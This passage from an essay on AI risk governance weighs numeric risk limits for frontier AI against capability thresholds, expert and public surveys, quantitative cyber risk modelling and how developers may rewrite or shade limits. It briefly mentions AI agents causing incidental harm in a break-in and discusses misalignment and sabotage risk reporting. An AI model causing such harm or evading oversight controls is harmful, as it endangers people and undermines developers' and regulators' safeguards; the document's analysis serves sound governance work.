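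Hand's formula determines how much care a developer should take, but it doesn't cap the risk that remains. A developer who has bought every safeguard worth its price satisfies the formula, whether the remaining risk is 2 in 10,000 or 1 in 50. The limit of B ÷ (B + H), by contrast, can rule out the release altogether.

If a legislature wrote "unreasonable risk" into law and told courts to use Hand's formula, someone would still have to estimate the probability and the loss. But Hand wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the burden of care was the only one of the formula's three quantities anyone could ever estimate, and that even this was often impossible.

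### Numbers that people have proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested one of the strictest limits. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in 10 million per year, then an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

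That multiple implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year, equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction spread over a century. Someone who expects the same 10% within a decade would get a multiple about ten times as large.

Russell's starting point is open to question. The NRC's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per year, a thousand times looser than his figure of 1 in 10 million for a meltdown. He makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown, so starting from the NRC's benchmark would give a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. A factor of 10 to 100 also seems lenient. If a meltdown killed 4,000 people, extinction would kill two million times as many, and tightening his meltdown figure in proportion to deaths would give a limit of 1 in 20 trillion per year. Russell argues convincingly that the limit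 for extinction should be stricter than the one for meltdowns, but he doesn't establish how much stricter.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of risk and that developers prove they stay below it. Its illustrative limits, which have no time period, are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control; 1 in 10,000 for misinformation and discrimination; and 1 in 1,000 for economic shocks and concentration of power. The paper calls a 1 in 1,000 chance "somewhat unlikely", while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's term for such a chance is "exceptionally unlikely".

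SaferAI found that no company combined severity and probability in its limits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it says such limits should be separate from the test results companies use as warning signs.

Limits from other industries are hard to apply to AI because each has its own unit. Aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion flight-hours, applied to an AI system that runs all year, comes to a chance of about 1 in 114,000 per year. But a popular model might run as a million copies at once, and if the limit applied to each copy separately, it would allow almost nine catastrophes a year.

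The Dutch guideline for chemical plants raises a different problem, because applying it to extinction gives a limit that no engineer could show anything meets. The guideline allowed accidents that killed ten times as many people only a hundredth as often. Extended from 100 deaths to 8 billion, it would allow extinction about once in 64 sextillion years (64 followed by 21 zeros).

There is more agreement about what level of risk is too high. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many frameworks for governing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". That is about 2% a year, which leaves a very wide range of possible limits below it.

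### What experts and the public would accept

Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts how to justify a risk threshold, who should set it and what it should do. None of the survey's 98 statements proposed a particular probability. The table gives average agreement on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model | 1.22 |
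| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on those of other industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
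| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts had no clear favourite among the first three ways of justifying a threshold. They agreed (0.82) that thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI, which weakens their support for borrowing them. Their average was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they considered current risk estimates unreliable. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, so its results may overstate support for them.

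Public surveys suggest strict limits but don't give a consistent number. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million and estimates that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher. That multiple depends heavily on the units, because he compares a flight lasting hours with forecasts that run to 2100.

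Half of the same respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. By the formula, they consider the catastrophe more than 99 times as bad as those benefits are good. But if the other half would accept the trade, then at least 44% of respondents both expected aviation-level safety and would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe. Those answers are very inconsistent, but understandably so, because only the second question offered something in return and people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart.

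Noetel reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the delay would prevent 360 million expected deaths, or 36 million for each year of waiting. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Counting only people alive now, going ahead immediately would therefore be better only if advanced AI could prevent more than half of all deaths from the start.

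Americans seem cautious too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, found that 64% of US adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is "proven to be safe". Because that standard is verbal, a legislature could not tell from the answer whether those people would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

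Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people care about, but harder to check reliably. They recommend that companies first set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. In their view, neither kind of threshold should settle the decision alone; companies can also consider risk estimates directly and use other criteria, such as ALARP or the consent of the people affected. If risk estimates become more reliable, they should count for more.

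A limit on risk can be converted into a capability threshold. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that someone uses a model to start a deadly pandemic. Analysts estimate that 100 people a year would try, and that 10 of them would get past the safeguards. Each of those 10 can then have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The company sets the capability threshold at the level of ability that would give a determined amateur that chance. If better safeguards let through only one attacker every ten years, the company could allow a model that gave that attacker a 1 in 1,000 chance.

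A risk estimate too unreliable to decide a release is still unreliable when used to set a capability threshold. But analysts can make the estimate before a particular model and its launch date are at stake, and critics can dispute each assumption separately. If they show that 1,000 people would try rather than 100, the threshold clearly has to change. Anthropic states no probability of disaster for its threshold on helping people with basic technical training, so critics can't correct that threshold in the same way.

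Companies may be less keen on this approach than others are. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts outside the private sector agreed on average that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (mean score 0.70), while private-sector experts were neutral (−0.08).

### Who chooses, and whose benefits count

A company that sets its own limit has a different B and H from everyone else. Suppose a release would earn a company $20 billion and be worth $100 billion to society, while a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. The company can't lose more than it is worth, say $500 billion. Its own interests justify a risk of up to about 1 in 26, while society's justify only about 1 in 1,000. Even an honest company that estimated the probability correctly would set its limit too high if it looked only at its own gains and losses.

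Russell makes a similar complaint more bluntly, warning that large technology companies are gambling with the future of the human species (Fortune, 2026). He told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also think that regulators should ultimately define risk thresholds, though they address most of their advice to companies. But governments have their own interests, such as economic growth and military advantage. In the Australian survey, only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% worried that the government would regulate too little.

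The panels that the surveyed experts preferred could balance these interests, but their membership matters. The experts gave more support to input from AI companies (1.12) than from the public (0.66), and some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That knowledge is essential for estimating a risk but much less relevant to deciding how much risk people should have to bear.

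Whoever sets the number also has to decide whether to allow a more useful model to pose more risk. Aviation's limit of one in a billion stays the same when an aircraft is carrying organs for transplant, but a limit of B ÷ (B + H) rises with every benefit a developer can claim. A company that predicts a cure for cancer would raise its own limit, and its prediction may be no more reliable than its risk estimate.

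Kaplan thought jurors receive no fixed number partly because the harm from a wrong verdict varies with the crime and the defendant. The harm from a wrong decision about an AI model also varies between models, so a single limit would be too strict for some and too loose for others. A regulator could reduce the problem by estimating the benefits once for a whole class of models and refusing to revise the estimate for each release. This would unnecessarily delay some useful models, but developers would have less to gain from exaggerating their models' benefits.

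### Can anything be worth a risk of extinction?

Someone who believes that no benefit could make up for human extinction is in effect treating H as infinite. The formula's limit is then zero, which no developer could meet, because nobody can prove that a risk is exactly zero.

A limit of zero can also be a mistake when AI could reduce other dangers. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 if AI advances rapidly, compared with 10% for one related to AI. If an AI system added a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction but removed a 2 in 1,000 chance by helping to stop pandemics, refusing to use it would make extinction more likely. Accepting the system doesn't require assigning a monetary value to humanity's survival, because both risks are risks of extinction. The developer would still have to show that the reduction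 is real and that no safer system could achieve it.

Trading extinction against ordinary benefits, such as wealth or longer lives, does require a finite H, and its size depends on whether future people count. Two legislatures that disagree about this could set limits a hundredfold apart, even if they agree on every fact about an AI system. If a system would save 8 million lives and extinction means the loss of the 8 billion people alive today, the limit on the chance of extinction is about 1 in 1,000. If extinction also means the loss of a hundred times as many people who would otherwise have been born, and the benefits don't reach those people, the limit is about 1 in 100,000.

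## Can AI risk be measured well enough to enforce a number?

Researchers can now put figures on some AI risks, but the figures are often uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more. If every credible estimate of a model's risk is above the limit, a regulator can still block the model without knowing which estimate is right. Deciding is much harder when the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, and so is showing that a model's risk is below a very low limit.

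### How to build a quantitative risk model

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modeling into building scenarios and estimating their risk. A scenario is a chain of events that leads from a hazard, such as an AI model's ability to write malicious code, to a harm, such as a hospital losing its records. Analysts then estimate how likely each link is and how bad the harm would be. A model's test scores are evidence about some of the links.

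SaferAI has applied this method to cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models in six steps:

1. Choose a scenario by picking a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Divide the risk into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Divide the chance of success further into stages, such as getting into a network and gaining an administrator's powers.
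3. Estimate each quantity for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, using crime statistics and past cases.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. Have a computer draw a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, multiply the values, and repeat this many thousands of times. The output is a distribution, which shows how likely each level of total damage is.

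The fifth step takes the most work. Nine cybersecurity experts each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and answered again. A single scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert, so SaferAI consulted people about only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, it had an AI model, Claude, play five invented experts.

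*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* proposes searching for dangers beyond well-known attacks. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and its means of acting on the world, and ask what harm each could lead to. They also start from possible harms and work out what the system would need to cause them. This may uncover dangers that nobody had thought to model, but assessors still have to judge how likely each one is, so they estimate likelihood only to within a tenfold band.

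### A worked example

The scenario that SaferAI took to human experts concerns criminal groups of about ten people. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software, steal and encrypt the companies' data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly damage as:

10 groups × 200 attempts each × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million

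The researchers derived each of these figures separately. For the number of groups, they started with about 700 criminal partners of ransomware gangs. They assumed that about 200 were groups of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Murray and colleagues found the evidence unclear on how many groups both steal and encrypt data. A critic who thinks the share is 80% rather than 40% can see that the final damage estimate should double.

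The researchers could also check their result against estimates of real ransom payments. If other ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these groups, victims would pay about $600 million a year. One industry estimate for 2024 was $813 million. No similar check is available for pandemics started with the help of AI.

Adding AI makes the estimate far less certain. For attackers with unrestricted access to an AI as capable as the best of late 2025, 90% of the simulated totals fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a 200-fold range. Those totals are based on the answers of experts invented by Claude. The human experts expected a much larger increase in damage, in some cases more than ten times as large.

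Two of the nine risk models implied that attackers would do less damage with AI than without it. This was partly because the invented experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. These experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the most extreme outcomes and lowered the average. The way an expert describes uncertainty can therefore affect whether AI appears to raise or lower a risk.

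Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as which defences to improve first. Their estimates would also not fit most proposed limits on catastrophic risk, because they give average damage per year, whereas a limit on catastrophes requires the probability that damage exceeds some very high level. The researchers acknowledge that rare, extreme losses need separate modelling.

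### What 22 experts left unresolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They did not agree on which mathematical structure suits which risk, or on how much detail a risk model should have. More detail can make a model more realistic but also requires more guesses.

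Another open problem is dependence between the parts of a scenario. Most current risk models treat the parts as independent, but an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack must succeed at five stages, and analysts think an AI is equally likely to give attackers a 90% chance at every stage or a 10% chance at every stage. Multiplying the average chance of 50% across five stages gives a 3% chance that the attack succeeds. But the attack would succeed 59% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second, so the correct figure is about 30%, roughly ten times higher. Estimating such relationships directly takes a lot of work, because a risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairs to consider.

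The experts also had no way to validate a complete risk model. Flood modelers can compare their predictions with records of past floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and the purpose of the regulation is to prevent them. Workshop participants suggested checking individual parts of the model instead, for example by measuring how much an AI helps novices in a hacking exercise and comparing the result with the estimate for that step. That could expose a bad estimate, but it couldn't show that the scenario included every important step.

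Analysts can't model every scenario either. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A regulator can block a model if its lower bound is above the limit, but a lower bound under the limit doesn't show that the model complies, because the missing scenarios could add any amount of risk. To approve a model, the regulator needs an upper bound, which is much harder to get.

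Participants tended to agree that the field needs several risk models for each danger. If models with different assumptions give similar results, analysts can be more confident in those results. Even when their estimates of total risk differ widely, the models may all indicate that one safeguard would reduce risk more than another. That is enough to choose a safeguard, but not to enforce a limit on total risk.

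Workshop participants reached no consensus on how often to update a risk model. They generally preferred to update it after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack, instead of only on fixed dates. They also worried that the field has too few resources to keep up. An approval based on last year's risk model could be out of date even if the estimate was good at the time.

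### How many clean tests would be enough?

A developer might test its model many times instead of relying on scenarios and expert judgement. If the trials are independent and each has a probability p of failing, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So after n trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

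For 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 in 100. The developer needs about 30,000 clean trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to show a rate below 1 in a million. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 rises to about 47,000.

If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, each trial of a model would have to be a full year of its use in the world. A test of 30,000 prompts is easy to run, but even if it produces no bad answers, it only puts an upper bound on the rate of bad answers per prompt, and only for prompts like those in the test.

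The prompts also have to be independent. If the developer wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 300 times, the 30,000 trials might provide little more information than 100 independent ones, which would support a bound of only about 3%. And ordinary prompts rarely reproduce the conditions in which a catastrophe would be likely, such as an AI agent with access to a power grid during a war.

Attackers are an even bigger problem, because they don't choose prompts at random. Suppose 1 in 100,000 wordings of a dangerous request gets past a model's safeguards. A developer who runs 30,000 random tests has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and would then be right to report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. An attacker whose software tries a million wordings can still expect about ten to work. A good attacker would need fewer attempts, since each refusal gives clues about what to try next. Jackson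 and colleagues note that most current tests use simplified, controlled conditions, while risk modeling requires evidence about opponents who adapt.

The model may also change after a developer measures its failure rate, and that rate may then no longer apply. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* points out that fine-tuning, which is further training on new material, can alter how a model makes decisions, and that a capable system may fail in ways its designers never considered.

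### Median, mean or 95th percentile?

Even if everyone accepts an estimate, it may both pass and fail the same numeric threshold. Suppose analysts' middle estimate of a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but they see a 5% chance that the true figure is at least 100 times higher. Their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve when each step along the scale multiplies the risk by the same amount. The width of that curve, σ, is ln(100) ÷ 1.645, or about 2.8. The mean is then

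mean = median × e<sup>σ²/2</sup> ≈ 1 in 100,000 × 50 = 5 in 10,000

| Figure | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Against a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Passes, at a tenth of the limit |
| Mean | 5 in 10,000 | Fails, at five times the limit |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | Fails, at ten times the limit |

A numeric rule therefore has to specify which figure counts. If it requires only the developer's "best estimate", the developer can report the median and pass.

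The median is a poor choice for catastrophes because it would stay the same if the worst possibilities became ten times worse. The mean weights every possibility by its probability, so it is the right figure for calculating expected deaths. But almost 90% of the mean in this example comes from the worst 5% of the distribution, where analysts usually have the least evidence. The 95th percentile matches a rule that requires 95% confidence. It is less sensitive than the mean to guesses about the extremes, but that is because it ignores how bad the worst 5% could be.

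A rule that uses the mean or the 95th percentile gives developers a reason to gather evidence. If better evidence left the median at 1 in 100,000 but showed that the 95th percentile was only ten times that, the mean would fall to about 3 in 100,000 and the model would pass a rule based on the mean. The 95th percentile would be exactly at the limit.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

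Experts disagree far more about AI than the analysts in this example do. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, those estimates are roughly 1 in 75,000 per year for the sceptics and 1 in 300 for the concerned group. If a regulator applied a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year to AI as a whole, AI would meet it by the sceptics' estimate but not by the concerned group's.

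Critics can reasonably object that a number like this should not decide whether a company may release a product. The risk researcher Terje Aven, whom Lohn quotes, goes further and wants to replace probability with uncertainty in the definition of risk.

The usual reply is that verbal ratings depend on guesses too. To call a risk "low", an official must judge how many attackers there are, how well the safeguards work and how much damage an attack would do. If the official gives only the word, nobody else can tell which of these judgements to challenge. Murray and colleagues published their figures, despite the large uncertainty, so that other experts could find exactly where they disagreed.

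This is a good argument for stating numbers, but a weaker one for enforcing them. An unreliable estimate can still help people find weak points, as the discredited reactor study of 1975 did. But if the same estimate automatically determines whether a company may release a model, a tenfold error can reverse the decision. A verbal standard lets an official treat the estimate as one piece of evidence among several, though it does not make the estimate better.

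Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that leaving out numbers can also hide overconfidence. They wrote it for a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they speak only for themselves. They reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, dated December 2023 to March 2025. These companies listed foreseeable dangers and tested for them, which is enough only if the list is nearly complete, the tests rarely miss anything and the safeguards rarely fail. None of the frameworks included a process for estimating how likely these failures were.

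Collman and colleagues use persuasion as an example. Anthropic acknowledged in its framework that highly persuasive AI could be dangerous, but left it out of the company's commitments because nobody understood it well enough. They reply that a poorly understood danger should be given a wide estimate rather than left out. An omitted danger can easily be larger than all the listed ones combined. Suppose the dangers on a company's list add up to a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that the company has overlooked another danger with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. On average, the overlooked danger adds a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, five times the total for the list.

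They want companies to publish their estimate of total risk, how reliable they think their safeguards are, how often their tests miss a danger, and how much residual risk they accept. They would accept guesses, as long as companies explain and revise them as they learn more. They suspect that companies avoid such figures because honest ones would look alarming, but admit that this is a guess.

Their criticism of what the frameworks left out is convincing. It is less clear that a company without a figure must be overconfident, since it could set its capability thresholds cautiously to allow for what it might have missed. Companies have made some progress since then. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers kinds of misalignment that nobody has discovered yet, although it rates them in words. Requiring a number doesn't guarantee humility, as NASA's managers showed when they put the risk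 of a space shuttle failure at 1 in 100,000.

### Belief and plausibility

In a report published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in May 2026, Lohn says he thinks a single probability is the wrong way to describe a risk that people know so little about. He would add two figures, called belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it will not.

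He explains them with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, of which one has a star and two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Only one side in six definitely has a star, so your belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen, and it would disappear if you looked at them.

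Belief and plausibility can distinguish between experts who give the same probability of AI catastrophe. Suppose two experts both say 25%. One might have strong evidence on both sides that supports this estimate, so belief and plausibility would both be 25%. The other might have hardly any evidence that catastrophe will or won't happen, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. A regulator might ask the second expert for more research before deciding anything.

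These figures still come from expert judgement, and combining them creates new difficulties. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will happen. If they don't know how to divide the rest of their belief between catastrophe and no catastrophe, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32% and its plausibility is 100%. If they assign all the rest to no catastrophe, their combined belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard formulas the analyst uses. Lohn accepts that the formulas can give strange results and that experts have had less practice with these figures than with probabilities.

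Either figure would also be hard to turn into a legal limit. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 on belief, a new model could pass because nobody had studied it. With the same limit on plausibility, the developer would need evidence that supports at least 99.99% belief that no catastrophe will happen, which probably no frontier developer could provide today. Lohn makes the more modest recommendation that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't.

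## Which form is easier to enforce, and which is easier to evade?

Drivers know before they set off what a speed limit of 70 miles per hour requires, but if the law only requires a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard. The duty is called an "open standard" here to avoid confusion with standards of proof.

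*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write than open standards, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who acts under them or applies them has to work it out again. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when people will use it often. Suppose a rule for AI models would cost $10 million more to write than an open standard, but would save $500,000 in lawyers and experts each time someone had to decide whether a model complied. The rule would recover its extra cost after 20 decisions. If new kinds of model made it obsolete within a year, it would need those 20 decisions within that year to break even.

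A regulator that approves every advanced model before release would constantly have to decide whether a risk is acceptable, which favours a rule. A court that hears a case only after a disaster might decide this once in a decade, which weakens the case for a rule. But Kaplow also counts the predictions people have to make about what the court will decide, and a developer has to make one at every release. Developers are also more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

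American negligence law already applies an open standard to AI developers, a duty to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes some advantages of this standard. Courts can adapt it to new technology without a new law, and a company that has obeyed every regulation can still lose a lawsuit if it ignored safety practices common in its industry. That makes it risky to do only what regulations require. But a judgment can take years or even decades, and no company can pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest catastrophes. The paper proposes using negligence law to supplement regulation rather than replace it.

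In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues expect specific rules to be easier to enforce than broad principles, but also to go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Because safety practices for frontier AI are still immature, they would start with broad principles, have regulators closely supervise how developers follow them, and add rules as knowledge improves. This plan depends on the supervision, because without it each developer decides what the principles mean.

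### When a number is not a rule

Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone settles the content of the law, not by whether it uses numbers or words. A police officer can check a driver's speed with a radar gun, but no instrument measures a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, someone must judge the estimate when the limit is applied, and expert estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of hundreds. Such a limit is therefore largely an open standard in practice. Words can make a firmer rule. For example, aviation regulators ban designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. This ban contains no probability and leaves engineers much less to estimate.

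Anthropic's early experience shows that enforcing a numerical rule depends on being able to measure compliance. Its public log of changes to its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. The company had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had also promised a sixfold safety margin for growth in the scale of its models, but it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and it found that it could not predict the margin confidently with existing techniques. An inspector could have confirmed the missed deadline by checking the dates, but could not have enforced the sixfold margin, even though it looked just as exact.

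Anthropic then extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them. A number can make a breach obvious, but the company can still relax the number afterwards.

### Rewriting the threshold

A company that sets its own limit in words can reinterpret or rewrite that limit as its models approach it. From March 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets the threshold at models that could replace the whole research staff, or automation that has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could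 replace every junior researcher but no senior one might not cross this threshold, though it would have crossed the old one.

Anthropic dropped a threshold it could no longer apply with confidence, but it kept much of the duty that the threshold was meant to trigger. The threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Anthropic had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The change therefore looks less like evasion than it does from the dates alone. The main reason Anthropic gave for the new policy was that other developers might not take the same precautions.

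Anthropic's change to its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is harder to assess. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The current version depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. In his review of the August risk report, Mowshowitz accepts this as the main danger but worries about looking only at that route. If a team already had a specialist and a model cut the time it needed to make a weapon from five years to one, the model would make an attack more likely without replacing the specialist, so it might not cross the threshold.

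Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a shortage of specialists may well be the main barrier. But Anthropic could use the same sentence to justify almost any change, and the sentence doesn't identify which models would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. The baseline in the new wording does make it harder to evade. Anthropic must compare the model with a world in which people have only the best AI of 2023, so it can't make a model look harmless by comparing it with last month's.

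Earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard for dangerous models no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic logged this as a minor revision. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The timing doesn't establish a motive, because a company learns most about a rule's faults when it is about to apply the rule, which is also when it gains most from loosening it.

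Mowshowitz says he now takes such policies seriously but not literally. He expects a company to change or get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it falls below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. But he wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to dismiss the crossing. He would allow some loosening, since a company that could never relax a rule would avoid writing a strict one.

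Companies can change numbers too, as xAI did when it dropped its draft thresholds for hacking. They can also reinterpret them. Anthropic's February policy referred to doubling the rate of AI progress, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, and described the change as minor. But if researchers became twice as productive while short of computing power, capabilities might advance only 30% faster. A limit of 1 in 10,000 deaths per year would be harder to change through a clarification, provided its author had defined what to count.

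### Shading the estimate

A developer can evade a fixed numerical limit by lowering its risk estimate. Suppose an honest estimate multiplies five uncertain quantities, such as the number of attackers and their chance of getting past the safeguards, and comes to 5 in 10,000 against a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the developer lowers each quantity by a third, a change small enough to defend as a matter of judgement, the estimate falls to about 0.7 in 10,000 and the model passes.

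The developer can also lower its reported risk, without anyone lying, by choosing which expert's estimate to submit. Suppose about two-thirds of honest experts give estimates within a factor of ten of the middle one. A developer that consults ten of them and submits only the lowest estimate will typically report a risk about 35 times lower than the middle estimate.

An even simpler way to evade a limit, whether it is stated in words or in numbers, is to narrow the scenarios it covers. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main threats in Anthropic's August report. The report's misalignment section also excludes honest mistakes, such as sloppy code. He objects that much of the harm in the events behind OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in was incidental to what the AI agents were trying to do. A developer with a numeric limit would gain even more from leaving such harms out,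 because each omission directly lowers its risk total.

Shading an estimate is probably harder to catch than rewriting a threshold. Critics can compare a threshold's old and new texts, and Anthropic publishes marked-up versions that make this easy. When an expert quietly picks 4% rather than 6%, there is no earlier text to compare, so critics have a chance of catching it only if the developer publishes each number and the evidence for it.

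### Would a jury punish a company for writing the number down?

Developers may have a legal reason to avoid numbers altogether. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people were severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs had an internal memo that put a value on deaths from fuel fires. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car, and the benefit, based on the memo's figures, was about $2.20. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told reporters.

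The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish this kind of analysis, and published the results in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). He gave 489 people eligible for jury service one of several versions of a case about a carmaker. The company could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system, or $4 million per life, and had decided against it. The versions differed mainly in whether the company had weighed the cost against the lives, and how. For a sequel, *Punitive Damages* (2002), he tested two more versions on 206 people. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives the results of both:

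| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, based on court awards | Same likelihood | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's own figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
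| Analysis, plus an explanation of how similar studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The company that placed the highest value on a life received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors took that value as a starting point they felt they had to exceed.

The effect is less certain than it looks from the medians. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003), a review of a book that includes the experiment, points out that the difference in awards between companies with and without an analysis was not statistically significant by the usual test. Awards were only about one and a half times as high with an analysis when compared by geometric mean, which extreme awards distort less than an ordinary average. Feigenson adds that "car company, burn deaths, cost-benefit analysis" may simply have reminded people of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for fires that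 Ford had decided were too expensive to prevent. ExxonMobil, which had an interest in punitive damages, partly sponsored the research in the book.

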